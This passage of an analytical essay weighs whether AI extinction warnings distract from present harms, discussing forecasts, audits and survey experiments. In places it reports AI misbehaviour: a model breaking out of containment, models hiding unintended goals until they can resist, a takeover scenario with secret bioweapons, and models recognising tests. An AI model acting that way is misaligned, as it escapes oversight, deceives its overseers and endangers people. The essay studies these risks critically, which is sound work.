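A civil servant might instead accept everything the speaker says about job losses and biased software, regard both as work for existing regulators, and treat extinction, the fifth item on the list, as one more subject for a consultation. She would still believe the speaker but give extinction less priority. The Center for AI Safety may have had a similar concern when it left AI's other risks out of its one-sentence statement. The experiments by Collins and colleagues would not detect her reaction, because they measured how convincing people found a claim and how reliable people found the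 speaker, not how much priority people gave the subject.

### Predictions that fail, and predictions that cannot

Most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, according to the introduction to an essay by Philip Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Ball himself complains mainly about claims with no visible basis. He writes that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at a chance of more than 10%, which "seems plucked out of thin air". He finds promises about AI just as poorly supported, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

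Other critics list predictions that failed. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam email within two years, and that Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cites the 1920s and 1930s, when a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

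Years earlier, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) had warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that too many unreasonable alarms could make all discussion of the subject seem inflammatory, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. David Rode of Carnegie Mellon University, who studied 79 predictions of climate apocalypse with Paul Fischbeck, made a similar point about climate change, saying that repeated failures "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science" (quoted in Labroots, 2021). In that case, doubt would spread from an extreme claim to a well-documented one.

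But these lists combine very different failures, and Gates's optimism about spam is no guide to Hubinger's judgment. The anonymous *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) is more relevant. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a machine far more intelligent than any human would probably exist before 2000. These are good reasons to doubt dates, including "by the end of the decade", but weaker reasons to doubt that something will ever happen, since a computer did eventually become chess champion. The archive also leaves out predictions that came true, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

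Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now?* that people can only ever observe extinction forecasts failing. Anyone who looks back at an old extinction forecast will find that it was wrong, whether the danger was imaginary or humanity was lucky. This doesn't excuse the forecasts Mueller cites, because many people would have survived a European war and could have recorded that the forecasters were right.

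Hubinger's estimate is also hard to refute because it is a probability. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that he is right and that there is no risk at all. After ten safe years, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that he was right only from 50% to about 47%. It would therefore be unfair to call his warning a failure in 2036. But there is also almost no risk that he will be proved wrong, which is a better objection than the lists of failures because listeners normally learn whom to trust by seeing who turns out to be right.

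Forecasters can partly answer it by predicting earlier steps. Wennerberg reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that matches the staff of an AI laboratory in 2027. If it doesn't arrive by the end of that year, people will have reason to trust the group less. If it does, they should take the group's other forecasts more seriously, though its arrival would not confirm that extinction follows.

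The wording of a warning also affects its credibility. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond, especially if they took each alarm as a definite prediction. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, and observes that missed eruptions also destroy trust. Unlike volcanologists, who can compare their warnings with past eruptions, people who warn of human extinction have no past cases to check against. They may also get less publicity if they word their warnings cautiously, since Rode and Fischbeck found that climate forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online.

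### The missing route to extinction

When CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's recent hacking incident. Ball thought interviewers should have pressed him further, because anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, sets out the objection more systematically. He uses a common formula in which risk is the product of three quantities:

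*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*

*H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* (exposure) is the value at stake, and *V* is how vulnerable what could be lost is to the hazard. The exposure in an extinction claim is enormous, but Benthall finds the hazard unclear. In one popular scenario, AI helps someone design a virus that kills everybody. The direct hazard is then the virus, just as the bombs are the direct hazard in a nuclear scenario. Other sciences have to determine whether a virus could kill everybody, and he does not think AI researchers have established the answer. If such a virus is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, so he would put more effort into public health and legal liability for anyone who creates one. He says he is "all for AI regulation", but he finds it odd that the warnings cause alarm about AI instead of about underfunded epidemiology.

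Benthall is right that an extinction claim needs support from outside AI research, but his formula also shows why AI could matter. If AI made a lethal virus cheap enough for a thousand times as many people to attempt, *H* would rise steeply, and controlling AI would be one sensible way to lower it. Even a delay could save lives if it gave vaccine makers time to prepare. The formula fits less well when the AI itself tries to dominate people, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton fears, because the AI is then the hazard. Benthall treats this as a separate problem and would ask, among other things, how far people could sabotage the machines' supplies of energy and components.

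Some people who warn of extinction describe how it could happen. In a scenario on the AI Futures Project's website, which Wennerberg quotes, an AI secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Speakers who give no such account seem to have no evidence, but a detailed account can also reduce their credibility. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described, and Critch and Krueger feared that people would take the whole subject less seriously if it reminded them of science fiction.

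A better reply is to examine possible routes to extinction without assuming that any of them works. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, did this with colleagues and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to a summary in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they concluded that AI could cause human extinction, but only with extreme difficulty. They judged nuclear war and climate change unlikely to kill everyone, and pandemics a greater threat. Vermeer remains sceptical but wants stronger safety measures.

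The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied that the method hardly matters, because once humans had permanently lost control, an AI could kill them over any length of time. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether one virus could reach every island, but it does not explain how humans would lose control, the step for which sceptics most need a mechanism.

The usual explanation is that training gives an AI a goal its makers did not intend, and that the AI hides this goal until it can resist them. Richard Seymour objects in Jacobin that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so its supposed goals cannot generate new ones, such as self-preservation. But a system that reliably finds ways around obstacles could be dangerous whether or not it has goals in Seymour's sense. Researchers can use tests and incident reports to assess how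 well current systems do this.

### What the OpenAI break-in can and cannot show

The break-in at Hugging Face, which Coxon cited, is evidence about whether developers can contain their models. For a similar failure to end in extinction, an AI would also have to keep operating after people noticed, obtain the means to kill on a vast scale and defeat every attempt to stop it. The incident did not test those later steps, so Worrall (2026), in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, is right that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday".

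Such an incident can still change a reasonable person's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it persuades two people to raise the chance of a serious containment failure from 30% to 60%, and that neither changes their mind about the later steps. One thinks such a failure would lead to extinction one time in five, so her total estimate rises from 6% to 12%. The other thinks it would do so one time in a thousand, so his rises from 0.03% to 0.06%. Both estimates have doubled, but hers is still 200 times his.

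Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that in this incident OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. These details make the incident weaker evidence that AI can defeat serious security, but stronger evidence that a leading company can be careless, and carelessness could contribute to a later disaster. Ball adds that news reports of a model that had "gone rogue" drew attention away from the company's responsibility. Such reports damage both kinds of claim by mixing them, because they obscure who is responsible for a present-day harm and exaggerate what it proves about extinction.

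Richards and colleagues describe checkpoints along any route to extinction that would warn people when the risk became more pressing. A containment failure can be one of those warnings, but it wouldn't settle whether the later checkpoints would hold. Critch and Krueger made the related point in 2020 that methods for making today's systems safe might also help with more powerful ones, but would create a false sense of security if they stopped working as AI improved.

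### Suspicion of marketing

Critics who call extinction warnings marketing often use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined it, and Seymour quotes him in Jacobin defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Neither Seymour nor Ball doubts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Whether warnings bring in money is a separate question from whether people should believe them.

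If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence either way. That is a good reason to disregard the warning, but not to lower one's estimate of the danger.

In experiments by Collins and colleagues, people believed a claim less after learning that an untrustworthy speaker had made it. Their belief fell by 0.7 points out of 10 in one experiment and 1.7 in another. People who deeply distrust AI companies may similarly become less worried about extinction because an AI company has warned of it.

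Two observations weaken the suspicion that fear of extinction is only a sales technique. The first is that some people who warn of extinction do not profit from doing so. Coxon forfeited equity when he resigned, and many academics who give the warning have no AI company to promote. The second is that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have both played down such fears, although their companies also gain from investment in AI. If fear of extinction were an obvious way to sell the technology, more executives would probably use it. Neither observation supplies the missing evidence about a route to extinction.

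Jones expects this suspicion to lead people to conclude that the companies are hiding everyday harms such as copyright theft, which would make those harms more believable. But if researchers who document such harms sign a letter on extinction alongside technology executives, people who see the letter as publicity may come to distrust the researchers as well.

### Politicisation

Critch and Krueger also warned in 2020 that beliefs about extinction from AI might become tied to political ideologies, as American beliefs about climate change had become tied to political party. They thought this would worsen discussion of the danger and make society less able to deal with it. They cited research suggesting that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, they would describe the risks to the public as smaller than they believed them to be.

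Some of this happened in September 2026. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's conclusions, described a campaign against him by people apparently on the right, including a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. That same week, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) grouped Coxon's warning with one about fossil fuels that it attributed to Greta Thunberg and with Paul Ehrlich's 1970 prediction of mass starvation. Its writers said they would be concerned if they had not already heard so many predictions of doom.

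But the sides did not line up neatly with the political parties. Ball recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders said people would have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts, while Seymour dismissed the same experts' fears in a socialist magazine. The editorial treated extinction as another environmental scare, and Seymour treated it as corporate hype. These examples show people rejecting a claim because of what they associate it with, but it would take polling to establish that belief in the claim now follows party loyalty.

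Bristow and colleagues explain how the division could harden. When people's opinions on many subjects line up with their group, each side finds it easier to stereotype the other. People with unexpected combinations of views make stereotyping harder, because they can explain each group to the other and their own side will listen to them. One example is a conservative who fears extinction from AI but has little patience with complaints about biased software. If an activist tells him he must accept both claims or neither, he has a reason to drop the one he already believes.

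## The argument for treating present and extreme risks together

People who oppose a strict separation of the two subjects argue that present-day harms and extreme risks have common causes, that lesser harms can build up until society collapses, and that the same safeguards would reduce both. For example, a conservative who worries only about extinction and an anti-discrimination campaigner could both want independent auditors inside AI companies, the first to look for models that might escape control and the second to look for bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) applies the argument to research and calls closer integration of AI safety and AI ethics "both necessary and feasible".

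### Common causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME essay, Brauner and Chan reply to the charge that the Center for AI Safety's statement, which they helped write, distracts people from present harms. They trace present and extreme harms to the same conditions: developers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition and weak accountability push organisations to use the systems anyway.

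Brauner and Chan give three examples. A health system's algorithm, meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, discriminated against Black patients because it estimated need from past spending, and hospitals had spent less on them. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead organisations to cut safety testing and hand more and more work to AI, including management and military tasks. If developers still could not make the systems behave as intended, humans could be marginalised or go extinct.

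This account fits some of the examples better than others. A tax authority has no competitors, and the health algorithm reproduced a history of unequal treatment that has no obvious counterpart in an extinction scenario. Ending the race between AI companies might have prevented the Bing episode and might make dangerous models less likely, but it would have done little for the Dutch families or the Black patients. Weak accountability is a better candidate for a common cause. Brauner and Chan point out that the people most affected by welfare systems had little say in automating them, and the public has little say in which models private companies build.

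Opacity is another problem the two fields might address together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a review of 3,555 papers, found that both fields worry about systems whose workings nobody can explain. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations for the people a system judges, such as rejected applicants, while safety researchers mostly want to inspect a model's internal workings to monitor and control it.

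The September 2026 Current Affairs essay *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* treats corporate power as the central issue. It argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why "ruthless private companies" have so much influence over the future. A reader can accept this without deciding how likely extinction is. But the title's remedy, that the product shouldn't exist, follows only from the extinction claim, since the maker of a hiring tool that discriminates may be able to fix it.

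### From accumulated harms to collapse

Common causes would explain why the two kinds of harm occur together. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote the review of 3,555 papers, had earlier argued, more boldly, that present-day harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe.

Decisive existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the best-known example, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and energy supplies to do so, and each gain makes it harder to stop.

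Accumulative existential risk is the possibility that many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is not. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make it hard for people to agree on facts, while mass surveillance destroys their trust in governments.
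2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading has made financial markets unstable.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
4. The blackouts crash the markets, and people riot.
5. Distrust and disinformation hamper the recovery, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
6. Governments cannot coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

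An example with invented numbers shows why the earlier steps could matter. Suppose society can survive any shock with a severity of up to 100. Shocks worse than that come once in a thousand years on average, and shocks worse than 50 come once in fifty years. If AI's lesser harms reduce what society can survive from 100 to 50, the chance of collapse rises from 0.1% to 2% per year, and from about 1% to about 18% over ten years, even though shocks are no more common.

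Whether resilience would fall that far depends on how quickly people repair the damage. If AI removes three points a year and reforms restore one, resilience takes 25 years to fall from 100 to 50. If reforms restore three, it never falls. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the way real people organise and resist. He also thinks people's reactions can do harm. The mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval, just as customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If he is right, extinction warnings could either provoke the opposition that prevents a disaster or add to the disorder.

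Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and economies and supply chains largely recovered after the pandemic. Her scenario also depends on an attack that blacks out three continents. That would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so the scenario does not show how much the earlier harms contributed. Finally, a permanent collapse with survivors is an existential catastrophe but not extinction, so even a convincing scenario gives no new reason to believe Hubinger's claim that AI may kill everyone.

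The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than the current dispute. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that humanity's potential might erode over a long time and that "near-term choices" could determine whether it did. The paper describes how AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer depend on humans or serve their interests. This route needs no enormous final shock, but without one it is harder to say when ordinary job losses become part of an existential risk.

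### One audit, two sets of checks

Several familiar safeguards could work against both kinds of harm. Incident reports could show a regulator that an agency has cut off many claimants' benefits for the same mistaken reason, or that AI agents at several companies have broken out of test environments. Human oversight could stop an unjust fraud accusation or an AI system's decision to attack. Liability works less evenly, because a rejected job applicant can sue but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The law would have to penalise earlier failures, such as poor containment.

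Brauner and Chan also recommend independent audits, in which outsiders examine an AI company's systems and practices. The checks would differ considerably between a hiring tool and a powerful general model.

| | Hiring tool | Model that may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Material the auditor needs | Applicants' records, hiring decisions, training data | The model, with and without its safeguards, and the company's security records |
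| Main check | Whether equally qualified groups have equal chances | Whether it can help a novice make a weapon, hack, copy itself or evade control |
| Timing | Before use and regularly afterwards | During development, before staff use it widely |
| Publication | Results in enough detail for applicants to challenge them | Main findings, without details that would help an attacker |
| Response to a failure | Repair or withdraw the tool and compensate applicants | Restrict, contain or stop work on the model |

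Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the hiring tool puts forward 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The women's success rate is 60% of the men's, and with this many applicants the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can then look for the cause. For example, the tool might penalise gaps in employment, much as the health algorithm produced wrong estimates of need because it relied on past spending.

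The other auditor may be looking for something that almost never happens. If she gives a model 300 opportunities to break out of its test environment and it never does, she can rule out only a breakout rate above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company runs the model on a million similar tasks, her result is still compatible with nearly 10,000 breakouts. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

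A company could therefore pass one audit and fail the other, and a single certificate calling its AI "safe" would conflate the two. But both auditors need access the company might not want to give, and neither can do the job properly if the company controls what they report. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a call from the safety literature for "audit reporting standards independent of the firms being audited". Anyone worried about either kind of harm has reason to support such standards.

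Brauner and Chan noted in 2023 that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition, but they could only predict that audits might catch an AI subverting human control. Tests for dangerous abilities have since had practical effects. In 2025, companies added safeguards against bioweapons in response to such tests, though they had run the tests themselves.

A shared programme could still neglect one set of checks. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that none of 2,182 AI safety papers named Black communities, and that research on harm to them in hiring and health was mostly framed as work on bias and published as ethics. Safety frameworks increasingly determine which tests researchers build. A government that paid for "AI safety audits" without specifying the checks might get only those in the right-hand column.

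### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The conservative and the campaigner do not need to settle their argument before they support the same audit law. Lawyers call such a bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that people agree on what to do while leaving their deeper disagreement unresolved. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this approach for AI policy when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They suggest four areas:

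- rules on publishing research that others could misuse;
- limits on military AI;
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation;
- protection of citizens from systems that covertly shape their behaviour.

For instance, one supporter of measures against disinformation might want to protect next year's election, while another might want society to remain able to recognise and respond to a catastrophe.

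Stix and Maas also argue from history. They contrast a public quarrel between two nanotechnology experts in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature, with scientists' united opposition to missile defences, which helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972. These cases are suggestive, but the scientists may have succeeded partly because both superpowers already had reasons to want a treaty.

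They acknowledge that such agreements can break down when AI changes, because nobody has established how far the agreement extends. Agreeing early may also cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. The worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named tests would be much more useful, though judging by the audit table, most of the argument would probably be about which tests to name.

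Cooperation is also easier when people evaluate a risk separately from its politics, including who gains from discussion of it. Risk managers already handle unlikely disasters and daily losses in the same process, and they can accept, reduce or transfer each risk, or stop the activity that creates it. A government could likewise acknowledge some risk of extinction and still spend most of its AI budget on reducing discrimination. Some critics will reject even this separation because they consider the choice of which risks to measure political.

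In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability and long-term safety could inform each other. But they argue that this stops when people adopt longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They reason that if even a 1% chance of extinction counts as the loss of almost infinitely many future people, no violation of anyone's rights today can matter as much. They favour starting from rights, formally assessing how an AI system affects those rights and giving the affected communities a say.

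Their objection is sound against that arithmetic, but, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, it does not apply to people who fear extinction for the sake of those alive now. Loi and colleagues also propose an accumulative route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to coordinate, and humanity cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but they give no estimate for either, so their route has the same uncertainty they criticise in longtermist forecasts.

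### Where the two subjects come apart

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other just because the problems they describe share a cause. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of present systems are small-scale examples of the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. The health algorithm shows that a system can pursue the wrong measure without its developers noticing, which is one step in many extinction scenarios. But it provides no evidence about whether a future system would resist correction, because the algorithm did nothing to stop people from changing the measure.

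Some remedies also conflict. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can test it for bias without asking permission, and a hospital that relies on it can keep using it if its developer changes prices or closes. But users can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it if it turns out that it can help make a weapon. Giving auditors private access to a closed model would allow testing for bias, but the hospital would still depend on the developer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say this dispute still lacks technical answers. They also cite a finding that methods for reducing language models' toxic speech can bias them against marginalised groups.

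Other measures help with only one kind of harm. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor large uses of computing power, which could reveal that a company is training a dangerous model. This monitoring would not detect a program that scores benefit claims for fraud, because such a program uses far too little computing power.

Another difficulty with the accumulative account is that almost any harm can become "existential" if the chain of consequences is long enough. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks are existential, but she leaves open how to set the threshold. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses her account to argue that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could lead, through polarisation, to catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment among its accumulative risks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative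 AI Risks* (2026) uses the term for risks that develop through people's repeated daily use of AI, and contrasts them with existential ones. "Accumulative risk" can therefore now mean either a type of existential risk or an alternative to it. Claims about extreme outcomes can be just as loose. When Samuel Marks warned of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", Benthall asked what could possibly be similarly bad.

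A stricter test would be whether removing a harm would noticeably lower the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. AI-aided attacks on power grids might pass. A single wrongful arrest would not, and a nationwide pattern of them would pass only if someone could show how much it weakened society. Failing the test would not make the arrests less unjust, and the Dutch families' claim to compensation did not depend on any forecast. Campaigners who argue that governments should fix biased software because it might end civilisation give listeners who doubt that prediction a reason to ignore the bias.

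## Survey experiments on extinction warnings and concern about present harms

Researchers can test part of the distraction hypothesis by randomly choosing who sees extinction warnings, then asking everyone about present-day harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

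### Three experiments from Zurich

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants for three survey experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced their samples for ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose a prediction after seeing the results.

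Each experiment had a control group that read no headlines and three groups that each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, on a single subject. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone and political slant the same across groups.

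The article concentrates on three questions. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi called this AI's capability, but came to suspect that the answers combined a harm's probability with its importance. So in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions to see whether the earlier results held up.

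The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers, in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect. The last column corrects for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
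|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
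| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale, so they had evidently taken in what they read. Their ratings of immediate harms were also higher in six of the seven estimates, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that they would fall. Only one of those increases remains statistically significant after the correction, which is too little evidence to conclude that extinction warnings make people more worried about immediate harms.

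The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the adjusted threshold. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, although they also thought them somewhat more likely. The drop might be a contrast effect, in which biased hiring software seems unimportant after five headlines about human extinction. There was no such drop in the third experiment. The gap between the two results is larger than chance would usually produce, and half the participants in the second experiment were British, so nationality may have played a part. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

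The published P values allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the third experiment could have missed. Its result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, and the ranges for capability and likelihood are similar. A large drop in concern is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one is possible.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd, because human extinction would presumably be worse than job losses or misinformation. The ten-point scale may have been too narrow to show the difference. If people give a nine or a ten to anything they consider serious, their ratings will also fail to show some changes in how they rank serious problems against each other.

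### What the result says about distraction

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people say they are less concerned about present-day harms. Participants were randomly assigned what to read, the headlines changed their beliefs about extinction, and their concern about immediate harms was high enough that it could have fallen substantially. The article's title is still slightly stronger than its results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

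*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In economics, two goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other. The best evidence that the two worries are complements in this sense is the increase of 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the increase was smaller and less certain in the third. There is stronger evidence that worry about extinction doesn't reduce worry about present harms than that it increases such worry.

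One reason for caution is that the survey reminded people of present-day harms. Someone who has just read about extinction may not think of biased software until a question mentions it, and then give it a high rating. That rating would not show that the problem hadn't come to mind unprompted. Hoes and Gilardi also measured some things closer to priorities and action, including a ranking of risks and willingness to sign a petition, but the article bases its test of distraction on the three ratings.

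Concern about present harms may also be hard to raise or lower. In March 2024, researchers told some Americans that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, even people who heard an early date did not become worried about losing their jobs, and one of the researchers, Anil Menon, called such beliefs "stubborn". If direct statements about jobs have so little effect on this worry, it is not surprising that headlines about extinction also have little effect.

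The pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement had been in the news the year before, so participants may already have read many headlines about AI risk. The experiments measured the effect of reading five more, not the effect of the original publicity or of hearing such warnings every week for a year.

The result is even weaker evidence about newsrooms, budgets and legislatures. A participant can rate both discrimination and extinction as serious concerns, but these institutions have to divide limited space, money and time. The experiments also compared extinction headlines with no headlines, while newspaper editors choose between stories. Officials may decide they should be seen working on extinction even if voters remain just as worried about bias. Researchers have to study what these institutions do to find out whether extinction warnings draw their attention away from present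 harms.

### A test of what moves people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which AI warnings make people act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, take extinction risk seriously and want public pressure for laws that would reduce it. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

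The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. The person picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In its simplest form, a message's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling, minus the share in which they picked it as least compelling. For example, a message shown 1,000 times and picked as most compelling 350 times and least compelling 150 times scores 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. The method prevents people from calling everything very important, which they can do on an ordinary rating scale.

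The jobs theme had the highest average score. The children theme came second and had the most consistent scores across its three messages. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

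Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of jobs as a topic to inflation and living costs, which make losing one's work feel like an immediate threat. Children's safety matters to supporters of both parties, and people in the researchers' focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming involved with chatbots. The researchers suggest that existential risk failed because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

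Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these causes apply to AI. Their results count somewhat against the first, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better than three other themes. The lack of personal experience fits the scores better, because people know what a bomb does. A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is improbable. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it less likely than immediate harms, and someone who doubts a danger has little reason to sign a petition about it.

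Present-day harms did not always score higher, either. Inequality, the theme closest to the traditional concerns of AI ethics, did badly, while a theme about mass death did better. Jobs may also be a less reliable motivator than the scores suggest, since what people pick as a reason to act in a survey may differ from what gets them to act. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

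A weak motivator is not necessarily a distraction, since a warning that people ignore is unlikely to take their attention away from other issues. MaxDiff scores are relative, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would persuade people. More importantly, the test did not measure whether hearing about one cause changes people's support for another. Suppose 30 out of 100 people would sign a petition about jobs and 10 would sign one about extinction. The extinction petition is a distraction if only 25 sign the jobs petition after reading both, but not if 30 still do. MaxDiff cannot distinguish these two cases.

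In this example, a campaign with room for only one petition would still get 20 fewer signatures by choosing extinction over jobs. That loss comes from the campaigners' choice, though, and would occur even if readers had unlimited attention.

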